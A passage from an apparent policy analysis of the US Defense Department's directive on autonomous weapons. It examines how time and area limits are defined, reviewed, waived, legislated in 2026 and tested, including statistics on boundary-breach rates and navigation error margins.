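Termination works differently for different weapons. A recoverable drone can break off, fly home and land, although its crew then needs a safe way to receive an aircraft with a live warhead. But the clause requires the drone to end "the engagement", not the whole mission, so it might drop one target and look for another. This seems reasonable if the drone stopped because a truck had driven out of its area. If it stopped because time had run out, the result depends on what "engagement" means. On the selection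 reading, the drone could give up on one truck at minute 20, select another and start a fresh 20 minutes, so the fallback would limit very little. The criterion for senior review uses the plural, "terminate engagements", which could mean that the weapon must stop attacking altogether, but a single plural is weak evidence for that.

An expendable munition can't fly home, but it can destroy or disable itself. In its paper on humanitarian benefits, the United States cited the clause while discussing self-destruction, self-deactivation (roughly, exhausting a part the munition needs, such as a battery) and self-neutralisation (roughly, disabling itself in some other way). The paper's other examples include anti-aircraft rounds that destroy themselves after a set time, so that shots that miss do less damage when they come down. Army engineers had also worked on .50-calibre ammunition that would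 break up after a certain distance. These rounds are unguided and therefore outside the directive, but they have about the simplest time and distance limits possible for a weapon.

A munition that ends an engagement by destroying itself or going inert can still hurt people. Self-destruction scatters fragments wherever the munition is. A munition that goes inert may leave explosives on the ground, and the directive doesn't apply to unexploded ordnance.

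Termination is hardest when a weapon is already in its final approach. A munition diving at 100 metres per second from 300 metres away will hit in three seconds, too little time for an operator to read and answer a request. The munition might be able to pull up, steer away or disarm itself, but some munitions can't do any of these, and steering away from a tank may mean hitting the house next to it. The clause makes no exception for the last few seconds, so engineers need to keep the weapon from starting a dive it can't finish within the time limit.

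The Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a drone that can circle before crashing into its target. According to Just Security, operators largely piloted earlier versions and had to give up control only at the final dive. With a weapon like that, any request for operator input has to come before the dive.

### A drone released at noon

A commander releases a drone at noon with a 20-minute limit. It flies at 100 km/h and has fuel for two hours. At 12:19 it selects a parked truck 3 km away, inside its permitted area. The flight to the truck takes 1 minute 48 seconds, so the drone would arrive 48 seconds after the limit ends.

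| Time | Event | Activation reading | Selection reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Commander releases the drone | 20 minutes begin | Clock has not started |
| 12:19 | Drone selects the truck | One minute left; must terminate or obtain input | 20 minutes begin |
| 12:20 | Drone would be 1.3 km from the truck | Limit expires | 19 minutes left |
| 12:20:48 | Drone would reach the truck | May attack only with the operator's approval | May attack |
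| 12:39 | – | – | Limit expires |

On the activation reading, the drone's software should calculate at 12:19 that the drone can't reach the truck by 12:20. The operator can then approve the attack or call it off, but if the link is down, the drone has to leave the truck alone. Better software would have ruled out the truck earlier, because the drone had to select any target 3 km away by 12:18:12 to reach it in time. At 12:19 it could still attack a target within about 1.7 km, and that distance shrinks to zero by 12:20. Treating the 20 minutes as a window from 12:00 to 12:20 gives the same results.

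If the 20 minutes start when the drone selects a target, it attacks the truck with more than 18 minutes left. But it could also select a truck at 13:30 and attack it as late as 13:50, an hour and a half after the commander probably expected the mission to be over. If the commander chose 20 minutes because friendly troops were due on that road at 12:30, an attack 48 seconds late might do no harm, but one at 13:50 could kill them.

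How much the readings differ depends mostly on how long the weapon can wait before attacking. With fuel for only 30 minutes, the drone could attack at most ten minutes after 12:20, while a gun turret on mains power could attack months later. The commander can avoid the problem by ordering that any attack be over by 12:20, because an attack at 13:50 would then be inconsistent with what the commander intended under any definition of "engagement".

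## Who approves, waives and rewrites the limits

A commander can make a drone finish its attacks by 12:20 only if engineers designed it to stop at a set time. Mission limits therefore depend on built-in limits, which are the range of times, areas and conditions that a weapon's design allows and can enforce. If a drone's software accepts flights of up to 90 minutes inside a boundary of up to 400 square kilometres, a commander can choose 30 minutes in a 10 km by 10 km box, but not three hours.

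The directive doesn't use the terms "built-in limits" and "mission limits", and it sets no maximum number of hours or square kilometres for either. Officials could approve a weapon that searches for 20 minutes and another that searches for 20 days, provided each can keep to what its commanders and operators intend. The organisations that design and approve weapons therefore decide how wide the built-in limits are.

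### Who designs the limits

The Army, Navy and Air Force departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies design the weapons. The 2023 directive also makes them responsible for testing, training, legal reviews and sending weapons to senior review when necessary. Their program offices and contractors probably have the most influence over built-in limits, because they decide whether a drone has a timer, how it works out its position and how large an area an operator can set.

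The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer, assesses what the armed forces need from a weapon, including its Key Performance Parameters, the main performance figures a design has to reach. These are often minimums, such as at least two hours in the air, whereas the clause on time and area limits calls for maximums. The chairman could also ask that a drone stop within a second of its deadline, or turn back before it is 50 metres outside its boundary, but the directive doesn't require this.

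The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees the writing of "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that don't use AI. These would usually cover a timer or a boundary check, since both are usually ordinary software. But whether an attack finishes on time can also depend on how quickly the weapon's AI recognises a target. For AI, the directive's testable requirements cover only carrying out the department's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI. Neither the under secretary nor the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer has an explicit duty to turn the time and area clause into a requirement for the AI.

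The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy receives every request for senior review and issues guidance on how to carry out the directive. The Under Secretary could use that guidance to fill some of the gaps in the clause without revising the directive, for example by counting the time a drone spends searching towards its time limit, or by requiring commanders to write the limits down.

### The review before formal development

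A weapon that needs senior review can't enter formal development until the under secretaries for policy and for research and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have all approved it. They must verify seven things, including that the design can keep to the time and area limits or, if it can't, will stop or ask the operator.

For the largest programs, formal development starts at "Milestone B", the decision to move from maturing the technology to engineering the finished weapon. For others, it starts after the preliminary design review at the end of the technology phase. The three officials are therefore judging a design, perhaps with some results from prototypes. They can check that the design includes a clock, a way for the drone to find its position and a rule for what happens at the boundary, but they can't yet know whether the finished drone will detect false navigation signals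 sent by an enemy.

A working group supports the officials in both senior reviews. Its members come from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and testing offices and from the Joint Staff. They must be federal employees or serving members of the armed forces, which excludes contractors. A military department can also ask the group whether a weapon needs senior review and what problems the reviewers might raise. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes Horowitz describing the group as "essentially a clearing house". A program office could learn from the group that its time limit looks too loose and change the design before the three officials see it.

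### What the review before fielding leaves out

The same weapon needs a second approval before fielding (making it available for real operations). The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the under secretary for research, and the other two reviewers stay the same. All three must again verify seven things, which do not include time or area.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
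|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Design makes it possible | Weapon, training and doctrine have demonstrated it |
| Time and area | Design keeps to the limits | Not listed |
| Risks to non-targets | Design and planned use account for them | Not listed |
| Safety and cybersecurity | Design addresses failures | Measures in place, with monitoring |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests assess performance and show rapid reprogramming |
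| Training | Not listed separately | Adequate, and in use |
| Operator's controls | Not listed separately | Easy for trained operators to understand |
| AI principles | Plans exist | Use will be consistent with them |
| Legal review | Preliminary | Complete |

The 2012 directive also included a time criterion in the checks before formal development but not in those before fielding. The 2023 revision added area to the pre-development checks and left the pre-fielding checks as they were.

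Despite the gap, the clause in the policy paragraph still applies, so the military department needs sufficient confidence that the weapon will stay within its limits. The reviewers can also ask about limits under other headings, since a drone that flies outside its boundary would hardly allow commanders to exercise human judgment.

Suppose tests show that a jammed drone strays 2 km outside its boundary before detecting the error. The first three officials approved the design before anyone knew this. The second list requires officials to verify that tests "assess" the drone's performance under realistic conditions, and a test that found this problem would meet that description. A careful official would surely ask what the test found, but the directive doesn't require anyone at that level to confirm that the finished drone stays inside its area.

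Human judgment, safety, testing and the law appear in the lists for both reviews, first as a plan or design and then as something closer to a result. Time and area could have followed the same pattern, even if the first review is about design and the second about performance. One more line in the second list, requiring proof that the finished weapon keeps to its limits, would fix the omission.

### Weapons that skip senior review

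The directive exempts four groups of weapons from both reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against sudden or overwhelming attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations
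- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

The two defensive exemptions cover only weapons that target objects such as missiles and drones, so a supervised gun that selects people as targets needs senior review even if it defends a base.

The exemption for defending unmanned vehicles is the loosest of the four on area. The exemption for bases and crewed vehicles covers only "local defense" against attacks that are time-critical or come in large numbers, but the one for unmanned vehicles has neither condition. A supervised drone escorting a robot boat could fly many kilometres ahead to look for threats, and its developers could still call this defending the boat. The area the drone covers would also move with the boat.

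The four groups of weapons exempt from senior review must still comply with the time and area clause, but the officials who conduct that review don't check that they do. The military department developing the weapon does most of the checking, through its ordinary acquisition process, its own tests and a legal review. The under secretary for acquisition must make sure that the department's acquisition guidance requires a record of why each weapon is exempt, but that record need not mention the weapon's limits.

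The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who is independent of the program offices, evaluates only the weapons under the director's oversight. These include the largest programs and any others the Defense Department designates. The military departments have to test the rest to the same general standard, but the director may never evaluate a cheap drone bought in small numbers. For an exempt weapon like that, the same military department may propose the time and area limits, build them in and decide that they work.

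The exemption is probably reasonable for a homing missile that flies for 40 seconds at a target its pilot chose. It is less clearly reasonable for a semi-autonomous drone that can circle for hours, because the exemption depends on what the drone's users intend, and the drone may be capable of much more. Combatant commanders are the main safeguard in such cases. They have to use each weapon consistently with its design, testing and approval, and they need specific approval before using an exempt weapon in a way its exemption doesn't cover.

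### When a new review is necessary

An approval covers a weapon only within a certain scope. A modified version needs both reviews again if it differs substantially from the approved one in any of five respects, and the difference takes it outside what the officials approved:

- its algorithms
- its intended missions
- its intended operating environments
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures its developers expect from an enemy

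Suppose the officials approve a drone that hunts for radars in open desert, and the Air Force later wants a version for crowded coastlines. Fishing boats and airports also have radars, so the change of environment is substantial and the new version should go back to the officials. A version for another equally empty desert probably wouldn't need to go back.

Time and area are missing from this list too. If engineers fit a bigger battery and raise the drone's maximum search time from 30 minutes to five hours, its targets, algorithms and environment may all stay the same. The military department could argue that it does not need new approval, although a longer search leaves far more time for circumstances to change, such as a ceasefire starting or a convoy passing through. The officials could prevent this by writing a maximum search time into the original approval as part of the intended mission,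 so that five hours would clearly fall outside its scope.

The rule also refers to "modified versions" and "variants" of approved weapons, so it is less clear that sending an unmodified drone to a new kind of place requires a new senior review. The commander still has to use the drone consistently with its approval, so an approval for deserts wouldn't cover a city. But if the approval was vague about where the drone would fight, the move may automatically trigger only more testing. The directive requires the military departments to watch for changes in the operating environment and to test again when a change weakens confidence that the weapon will avoid unintended engagements.

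The protection the reviews give therefore depends heavily on how precisely officials describe what they approve. An approval for "counter-radar missions" would leave room for almost any time and area, while one for "up to one hour over unpopulated terrain" would leave very little.

### What is known about past reviews

The public can't see how precise those approvals are, or whether there have been any. In March 2019, the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed senior review. That could mean that the department wasn't developing autonomous weapons of the kind that need approval, that it had designed its weapons to fit the exemptions, or that its more ambitious projects were still in research.

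The department has been much less open since it reissued the directive. In August 2023, an unnamed senior official told DefenseScoop that "we have started that process" and indicated that the details were classified. The official may have meant that a weapon was under review, or only that the new working group was meeting. A spokesperson later declined to comment on any particular weapon or to say more about systems that had gone through the process or were still in it.

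Nothing more definite seems to have come out since. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service noted that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. In June, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive. The public record contains a clear statement that no reviews had taken place up to March 2019, a vague suggestion of activity in 2023, and no named weapon.

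A law passed for fiscal year 2025 requires the Secretary of Defense to send the congressional defence committees a full report each year, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The committees can use it to ask what limits a weapon has, so their members should know more than outsiders, who can't tell whether reviewers have ever rejected a time limit as too long or what reviewers think "timeframe" means.

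### How far the waiver reaches

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The vice chairman or any one of the three under secretaries involved in the reviews can request a waiver. The directive doesn't define "urgent", limit how long a waiver lasts or require the Deputy Secretary to attach conditions.

The waiver covers "the requirements in this section and Paragraph 1.2.c". "This section" is Section 4, which lists the things to verify, and Paragraph 1.2.c requires senior approval for certain weapons. The waiver doesn't cover Paragraph 1.2.a, which contains the time and area clause.

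If the Navy urgently needs a drone that hunts for mobile missile launchers, the Deputy Secretary can waive both reviews, including the check that the drone's design keeps to its limits. But a waiver can't authorise a drone with no limits. The Navy still needs sufficient confidence, from testing and training, that the drone will complete its attacks within the intended time and area. If the drone can't, it has to stop or obtain input from its operator.

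Waiving senior review can still weaken the limits in practice. No senior official outside the Navy then has to verify that the design meets them, and the Navy judges its own drone by the looser standard of the policy paragraph. It would also do so in a hurry, since urgency is the reason for the waiver.

Section 1061 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy, now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. AGORA's database entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* lists the provision as enacted. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, a notice has to describe the weapon, the reasons for the waiver and how long the department expects the waiver to last, an estimate the directive doesn't require. The notices go to the defence committees, but a committee can't undo a waiver simply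 by objecting to it.

The Deputy Secretary also approved both versions of the directive, so that office could rewrite the policy paragraph even though a waiver can't cover it. A rewrite would be more visible than a waiver, because a law passed for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons.

### The update ordered in June 2026

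President Donald Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. On 24 July, Just Security still described the update as pending. No new version appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 clause remains the latest known wording. The department may have missed the deadline or finished an update without publishing it. It published the 2012 and 2023 versions, but the memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, which might contain some new rules.

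The memorandum doesn't mention time or area limits. It directs the department to account for rapid changes in AI, to adopt AI systems deliberately and in a way that respects the chain of command, and to follow the administration's general policy on military AI. That policy calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for AI that is reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which an operator can't do when the link to a weapon is down.

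The senior review looks more vulnerable to change than the clause on time and area limits. Officials in a hurry could easily see two rounds of approval by three senior people as a barrier, whereas a time limit is easy to build into a drone that already has a clock. If the department shortened or abolished the review but left the clause alone, every weapon would be in roughly the position of one with a waiver. It would have to keep to its limits, but no senior official would have to verify that it could. The law on waivers would then apply to little, because waivers are only needed for weapons that require a review.

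The memorandum orders annual reviews in place of the ten-year cycle, which could make the rules less stable for developers. If a weapon passes its first review in 2027 and reaches its second in 2030, the clause might change every year in between.

The Pentagon's public comments have added some confusion. A defence official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". In the usual sense of the phrase, this is wrong, because the directive permits autonomous weapons. The statement is closer to the directive if the official meant that a person always decides to use the weapon and sets its limits before launch. In that case, the time and area limits are a large part of what "in the loop" means.

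Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was less worried about the update because he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. This is a fair point about weapons that might hit American troops, but it is less reassuring about limits that protect other people, because a drone that searches longer than its commander intended may also destroy more enemy equipment.

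### Senator Gallego's letter

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps combat veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) credits the 2023 directive with ensuring that weapons "are geographically delimited in use" and "allow for termination". He argues that a hasty update could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians.

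His description is accurate as long as "delimited" doesn't mean "small", since a commander could intend an area as large as the weapon's range. He leaves out the time limit.

The letter gives a practical reason to care about area that the directive doesn't mention. American forces depend on bases in other countries and on permission to fly through those countries' airspace. If a drone killed civilians in a host country, the government there might close a base or its airspace. Gallego warns that an enemy might manipulate a badly tested weapon to cause this. For example, an enemy could use false navigation signals to lure a drone across a border.

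The letter's six questions cover friendly fire, protection for civilians in host countries, manipulation by enemies and whether the department briefs allies about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory. Gallego does not ask whether the new directive will keep the area limit, so Hegseth could answer all six questions without saying whether it will. Gallego requested a reply by 26 June and copied the letter to Emil Michael, who as under secretary for research is one of the three officials in the first senior review. The week after the letter, Gallego told NOTUS that he hadn't heard back, though the deadline had not yet passed. No public reply seems to have appeared since.

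### The bills in Congress

Congress could remove the department's control over the limits by writing them into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 would partly do this. The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, Breaking Defense (2026) reported, and sent it to the full Senate on 15 June.

The Arms Control Association's account of the bill mentions fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, but no limit on time or area. The bill also has a provision that would write senior review into law. If that provision included the review's criteria, the time and area criterion would become law too, though only for weapons that need the review. If it covered only the procedure, the department could later delete the criterion and still hold the reviews.

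The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These records could eventually show how often weapons exceed their limits. The bill would give a large role to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

A separate bill by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would explicitly put time and area limits into law. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, would require each weapon to finish its attacks "within a designated timeframe and designated geographic area", and to attack only targets from a designated set. The word "designated" improves on the directive because it suggests that somebody has to name the limits rather than just have them in mind. The bill would also require explicit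 human authorization before a weapon could expand its own time or area limits.

Several other parts of the bill would change how the limits work:

- **Fallback:** a weapon that couldn't keep to its limits would have to stop until both an operator and a commander had evaluated the situation. Under the directive, the operator's input is enough.
- **Lost communications:** a weapon on an unmanned platform could not select and engage new targets after losing its link. The 2012 directive had a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons, but this one would also cover autonomous weapons.
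- **Exemptions:** a supervised defence would need senior review if its engagement zone took in densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure.

The rule on lost communications might matter more than the time and area limits. It covers unmanned platforms, so a drone that hunts for radars without contacting its operator would have to stop hunting once its link failed, however short its mission or small its area. Supporters of autonomous weapons would object that working without a link is one of the main reasons to build them.

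The HALO Act also has weaknesses. It covers only weapons that use AI to generate, recommend or engage targets or courses of action, so an older radar-hunting drone with simpler software might not be covered. It doesn't define "engagement", so it is unclear whether the time spent searching counts. Its checks before fielding omit time and area, as do the directive's. Before a weapon could materially expand its area, the "designated commander" would have to review the change. The bill defines this person as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, who may be a four-star general. Few generals could review a request from a drone with ten minutes of battery left in time, so in practice most drones would have to stop.

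The HALO Act went to the Armed Services Committee on 8 June. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee's own bill mostly followed a different proposal, by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. In the House, the Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defence bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, according to MeriTalk. That version doesn't appear to contain an equivalent time and area limit. Both chambers have to agree on one text before the president can sign it, and neither defence bill seems to have become law by early December. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

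### Autonomous Warfare Command

A new military command may also change who decides the limits. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programs under one four-star officer. A memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin initial operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Senate committee's bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would create a similar body called the United States Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command.

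Under the directive, the military departments normally design weapons and the combatant commanders use them within the terms of the approval. Special Operations Command is the exception, a combatant command that the directive also lists among the designers. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", meaning powers similar to those of the Army or Navy. The department plans to discuss these authorities and the command's powers to buy weapons with Congress by the end of December. Service-like authorities would make the command much more like Special Operations Command than an ordinary combatant command.

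A single headquarters could make built-in limits more consistent by requiring the same boundary format, default time limit and response to a lost link in every drone it buys. Otherwise, the Army and Navy might buy drones that define boundaries differently or respond differently when time runs out, and an operator who switched between them could easily make a mistake.

On the other hand, the command's mission is to build unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers. If it also handled testing and doctrine, it would judge the limits of its own exempt weapons while under pressure to field them. The military departments already have this conflict of interest, but the new command would have it for drones across all the armed forces. Its influence over mission limits would depend on whether it ran attacks itself or supplied drones to regional commanders. The Arms Control Association reports that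 the Senate committee's version would make the command responsible for both "doctrine development" and "operational employment".

The published plans don't remove the under secretaries or the vice chairman from senior review. However, according to Vincent, the November memo said the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation. Senior review is only department policy for now, so a secretary could reassign those approvals by changing the directive. Unless the directive or a delegation gives the new commander a role in design, that officer will have the same duties under the directive as other combatant commanders, which include using weapons within their approval and planning missions with them, but not deciding what limits engineers build in.

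## How testing checks the limits and how they can fail

Whoever decides how wide a weapon's built-in limits are, testers have to find out whether the finished weapon keeps to them. The work has four parts:

- In verification, engineers and government testers check that the weapon matches its specification.
- In validation, they check that a weapon built to that specification does what its users need.
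- In developmental testing, contractors and government test teams look for faults while engineers can still fix them cheaply.
- In operational testing, a separate test agency has typical military users operate the weapon in realistic conditions.

The military department developing the weapon is responsible for all four. The under secretary for research oversees developmental testing, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the standards for operational testing. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how the test agencies should plan and run operational tests of autonomous systems.

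### What the testing rules leave out

Section 3 of the Department of Defense's directive sets out tests to ensure that weapons function as anticipated and are robust, but it doesn't mention time or area.

Testers still have to check the limits, because the clause relies on testing under Section 3, and a drone that attacks outside its area is not functioning as anticipated. But Section 3 contains no instruction to fly a drone up to its boundary and observe what it does.

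The current guidance, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), has the same gap. It reprints the requirements in Section 3, but its summary of the directive leaves out the clause, and it doesn't appear to mention limits on the time or area of an engagement anywhere else. The guidebook also excludes automatic systems "without complex rules", so some older homing missiles may fall outside it even though the directive covers them.

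The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing requires test plans to satisfy the directive where it applies, and to account for conditions that could push a system outside its "expected parameters and quantified bounds". The manual doesn't mention the time and area limits either, but a 30-minute limit is surely a quantified bound, so a careful planner would include it.

The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, or to generative AI. The department plans to add them when test methods mature. A drone that learned its search pattern through reinforcement learning would still have to comply with the directive, but its testers would have less guidance on how to show that it does.

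### What a tester has to show

To test a drone with a 30-minute limit and a 10 km by 10 km operating area, testers need precise requirements, but the Department of Defense's guidebook warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often vague or contradictory. It gives the example of a robot arm that must grasp a tool but must not touch any objects. "Stay inside the area" would similarly conflict with a requirement to pursue every target the drone selects. A more testable requirement would be that the drone must not begin a dive that would end after the deadline or outside the boundary.

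To meet that requirement, the drone has to measure time correctly. A wrong deadline matters far more than clock drift, which would be only a few hundredths of a second after 30 minutes with an ordinary quartz clock. Suppose a crew enters a deadline of 12:20 in local time, but the software reads it as Coordinated Universal Time, the world's reference time. In a country three hours ahead, the drone would keep attacking until 15:20 local time. Testers should also restart the drone's computer in mid-flight to check that the 30 minutes don't begin again.

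The drone also has to calculate its position and how wrong that position might be, then act before it reaches the boundary. At 100 km/h, a drone that banks at 30 degrees needs about 136 metres to turn away from a line it is flying straight towards. If its software checks the position only once every five seconds, the drone could travel another 139 metres before it starts to turn.

Testers also need to confirm that the fallback works, including that a drone waits for its operator's answer when it is supposed to. If the drone stops, they need to know why. If a drone turned back only because it was following a bend in a road, its path would look correct on a map, but the flight would be no evidence that its boundary check works. The guidebook recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which records the data and decisions inside the software and would let testers see whether the boundary check caused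 the turn.

All of this has to work despite enemy interference. Jamming drowns out radio signals, and spoofing replaces them with false ones. Either can affect navigation, and jamming can also cut the drone off from its operator.

A drone can usually detect the loss of its satellite signal, but a false signal may look normal. The software then has to detect a conflict between that signal and another source, such as the drone's motion sensors. According to the guidebook, few proven techniques exist for testing whether an autonomous system can itself diagnose and reduce such vulnerabilities. An area limit may therefore be hardest to test in the conditions where it is most likely to fail.

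Testers can't do all of this with live weapons. The guidebook recommends starting with individual components and simulations, then building up to the whole system. Running the real software on the same type of computer the weapon uses shows whether the software makes decisions quickly enough, which matters for the time limit. Testers can then fly a real drone against simulated targets, and later against physical ones on a closed range.

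Testers can try the software on a cheaper aircraft first. But a stand-in that turns more tightly might stay inside a boundary that the real weapon would cross, so testers would have to repeat the boundary tests on the weapon itself. They also need to separate the weapon's limits from the test range's safety equipment. If a range safety officer shuts down a drone at the boundary, the drone has failed that trial, even though it never left the permitted area.

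### "Sufficient confidence" in numbers

If a drone stays within its limits in 300 independent trials, testers can conclude with 95% confidence that its breach rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 trials without a breach would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. When there are many trials and no breaches, dividing three by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the breach rate at 95% confidence.

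| Trials | Breaches | Breach rate is below, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 75 | 0 | 3.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

A breach rate of 1% may be too high for a weapon that military forces use in large numbers. If 100 drones with that rate fly independently on one mission, there is a 63% chance that at least one will breach its limits. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a breach. If each trial ends in a real attack by an expendable drone, the testing destroys about 3,000 drones.

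Such a test can also fail a good weapon. A drone that breaches its limits once in 1,000 flights has about a 26% chance of at least one breach in 300 trials. Engineers might find the cause and fix it, but the 299 clean trials would have been run on the older version of the software.

The result applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Three hundred flights without a breach over a desert with good satellite signals show very little about a jammed drone over a city. If testers divide the 300 flights equally among normal conditions, jamming, spoofing and a lost link, they have 75 for each. Even with no breaches, they can show only that the breach rate under spoofing is below 3.9%.

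The trials also have to test the limits themselves. If the drone finds a target in the middle of its box after five minutes, the flight adds a trial with no failures but tests neither limit. A trial should count only if the drone would have gone past a limit had it not stopped or obtained operator input. Repeating one flight 300 times wouldn't help much either, because a fault that appears only at certain coordinates might never show up.

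The Department of Defense's guidebook estimates that weather, terrain, clutter and enemy actions can combine in billions or trillions of ways, so live trials can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Simulations can cover far more, but their results are only as good as the model. The guidebook recommends alternating between large batches of simulations and a few accurate, expensive tests, and correcting the model when their results differ.

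It also recommends searching for conditions in which performance changes sharply, such as the wind speed at which a drone starts to overshoot its boundary. This is a better way to find faults than flying random missions, but it makes the 95% calculation harder to use. Testers who choose the hardest cases will probably see more breaches than crews would in normal use. If they miss those cases, they may see fewer.

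For this reason, testers shouldn't rely only on a count of clean flights. The guidebook suggests an "assurance case", which breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. The broad claim might be that the drone completes its engagements inside its limits, and the smaller claims would cover the clock, the position estimate, the turn at the boundary and the response to a lost link. Reviewers could then see, for example, that the evidence on timing was strong but the evidence on spoofing came entirely from simulation.

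The under secretary for research oversees the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, which could include a maximum rate at which a weapon breaches its limits. For weapons in senior review, test plans must meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". A drone that operates near a city should therefore need stronger evidence than one that searches for ships in empty ocean, but the directive doesn't specify how much stronger.

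### What a 2 km position error does to the area

A weapon whose calculated position may be wrong needs a margin inside its boundary. If a drone's position error can grow to 2 km, it may be 1 km outside the boundary when its calculated position is 1 km inside. To be safe, it has to keep its calculated position at least 2 km from each side. In a box 10 km by 10 km, that leaves a square 6 km by 6 km, or 36 of the original 100 square kilometres, while a box 4 km by 4 km would have no usable area.

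To make up for this and keep 100 square kilometres usable, the commander could enlarge the box to 14 km by 14 km, or 196 square kilometres. But a drone that was 2 km off could then attack anywhere in the larger box, so the commander would have to accept attacks throughout it.

A shorter mission can leave more of the area usable, because position errors often grow over time when a drone navigates by its motion sensors alone. If the error grew steadily to 2 km over 30 minutes, it would be 1 km after 15 minutes, and the shorter mission would leave 64 square kilometres usable instead of 36. Testers who examined the time and area limits separately could miss this connection.

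The margin works only if the error never exceeds 2 km. If testers found that the error stayed below 2 km on 95% of flights, the drone could still leave its box on some of the others. Spoofing is worse because it can also corrupt the drone's estimate of its own error. The software might estimate an error of 10 metres when the drone is actually 3 km from its calculated position, and neither the position nor the error estimate would trigger the fallback. Testers therefore have to check the error estimate as well as the position.

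### How the limits fail

A wrong position can be hard to detect from the drone's own records, since they may show it inside the box even when it is outside. Testers need an independent track, such as one from the test range's radar, to compare with those records. During a real mission, signs of a wrong position might include a sudden jump in the calculated position or a growing disagreement between the satellite receiver and the motion sensors.

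A drone that works perfectly can still attack the wrong place if the operator enters its boundary incorrectly. One wrong digit in the first decimal place of a latitude moves a point by at least 11 km, so if the operator makes that mistake when entering the centre of a 10 km box, the new box won't overlap the intended one. The error shows up as a mismatch between the commander's order and the map on the operator's screen.

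To find out how often this happens, operational testers need to watch trained crews enter boundaries under time pressure and record how many mistakes they make and how many they catch, because testing the drone alone won't show it. The Department of Defense's manual supports this approach by requiring testers to evaluate how usable a system is and whether its users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour.

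An attacker who got into the software might also change a boundary. The directive requires repeated cyber testing, and the Pentagon has since issued a manual on cyber developmental testing (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*).

Even when the drone's position and boundary are both correct, it can strike outside the permitted area because the target moves. A truck travelling at 60 km/h covers about 167 metres during a ten-second dive. If it is 100 metres inside the boundary and driving straight towards it when the dive begins, the drone will hit it outside the permitted area. The software therefore has to predict where the truck will be at impact as well as check where it is now. Testers can look for dives that began with the target inside the permitted area and ended with an impact outside it.

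The fallback can also fail to trigger. The clearest sign is a record of the drone passing a limit without ending the engagement or contacting its operator. A less obvious sign is that the drone sent its operator a request but attacked before an answer arrived. Both failures might happen only when two events almost coincide, such as the drone selecting a target just as its time runs out. If one part of the software starts an attack while another is ending the mission, the result may depend on which acts first. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends deliberately creating such conflicts, along with invalid inputs and network failures, to see whether the system fails safely.

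### Software changes after testing

A limit that worked in testing can stop working after an update. The directive requires testing after changes to make sure they haven't weakened "critical safety features". It doesn't list time and area limits among those features, but they should clearly count.

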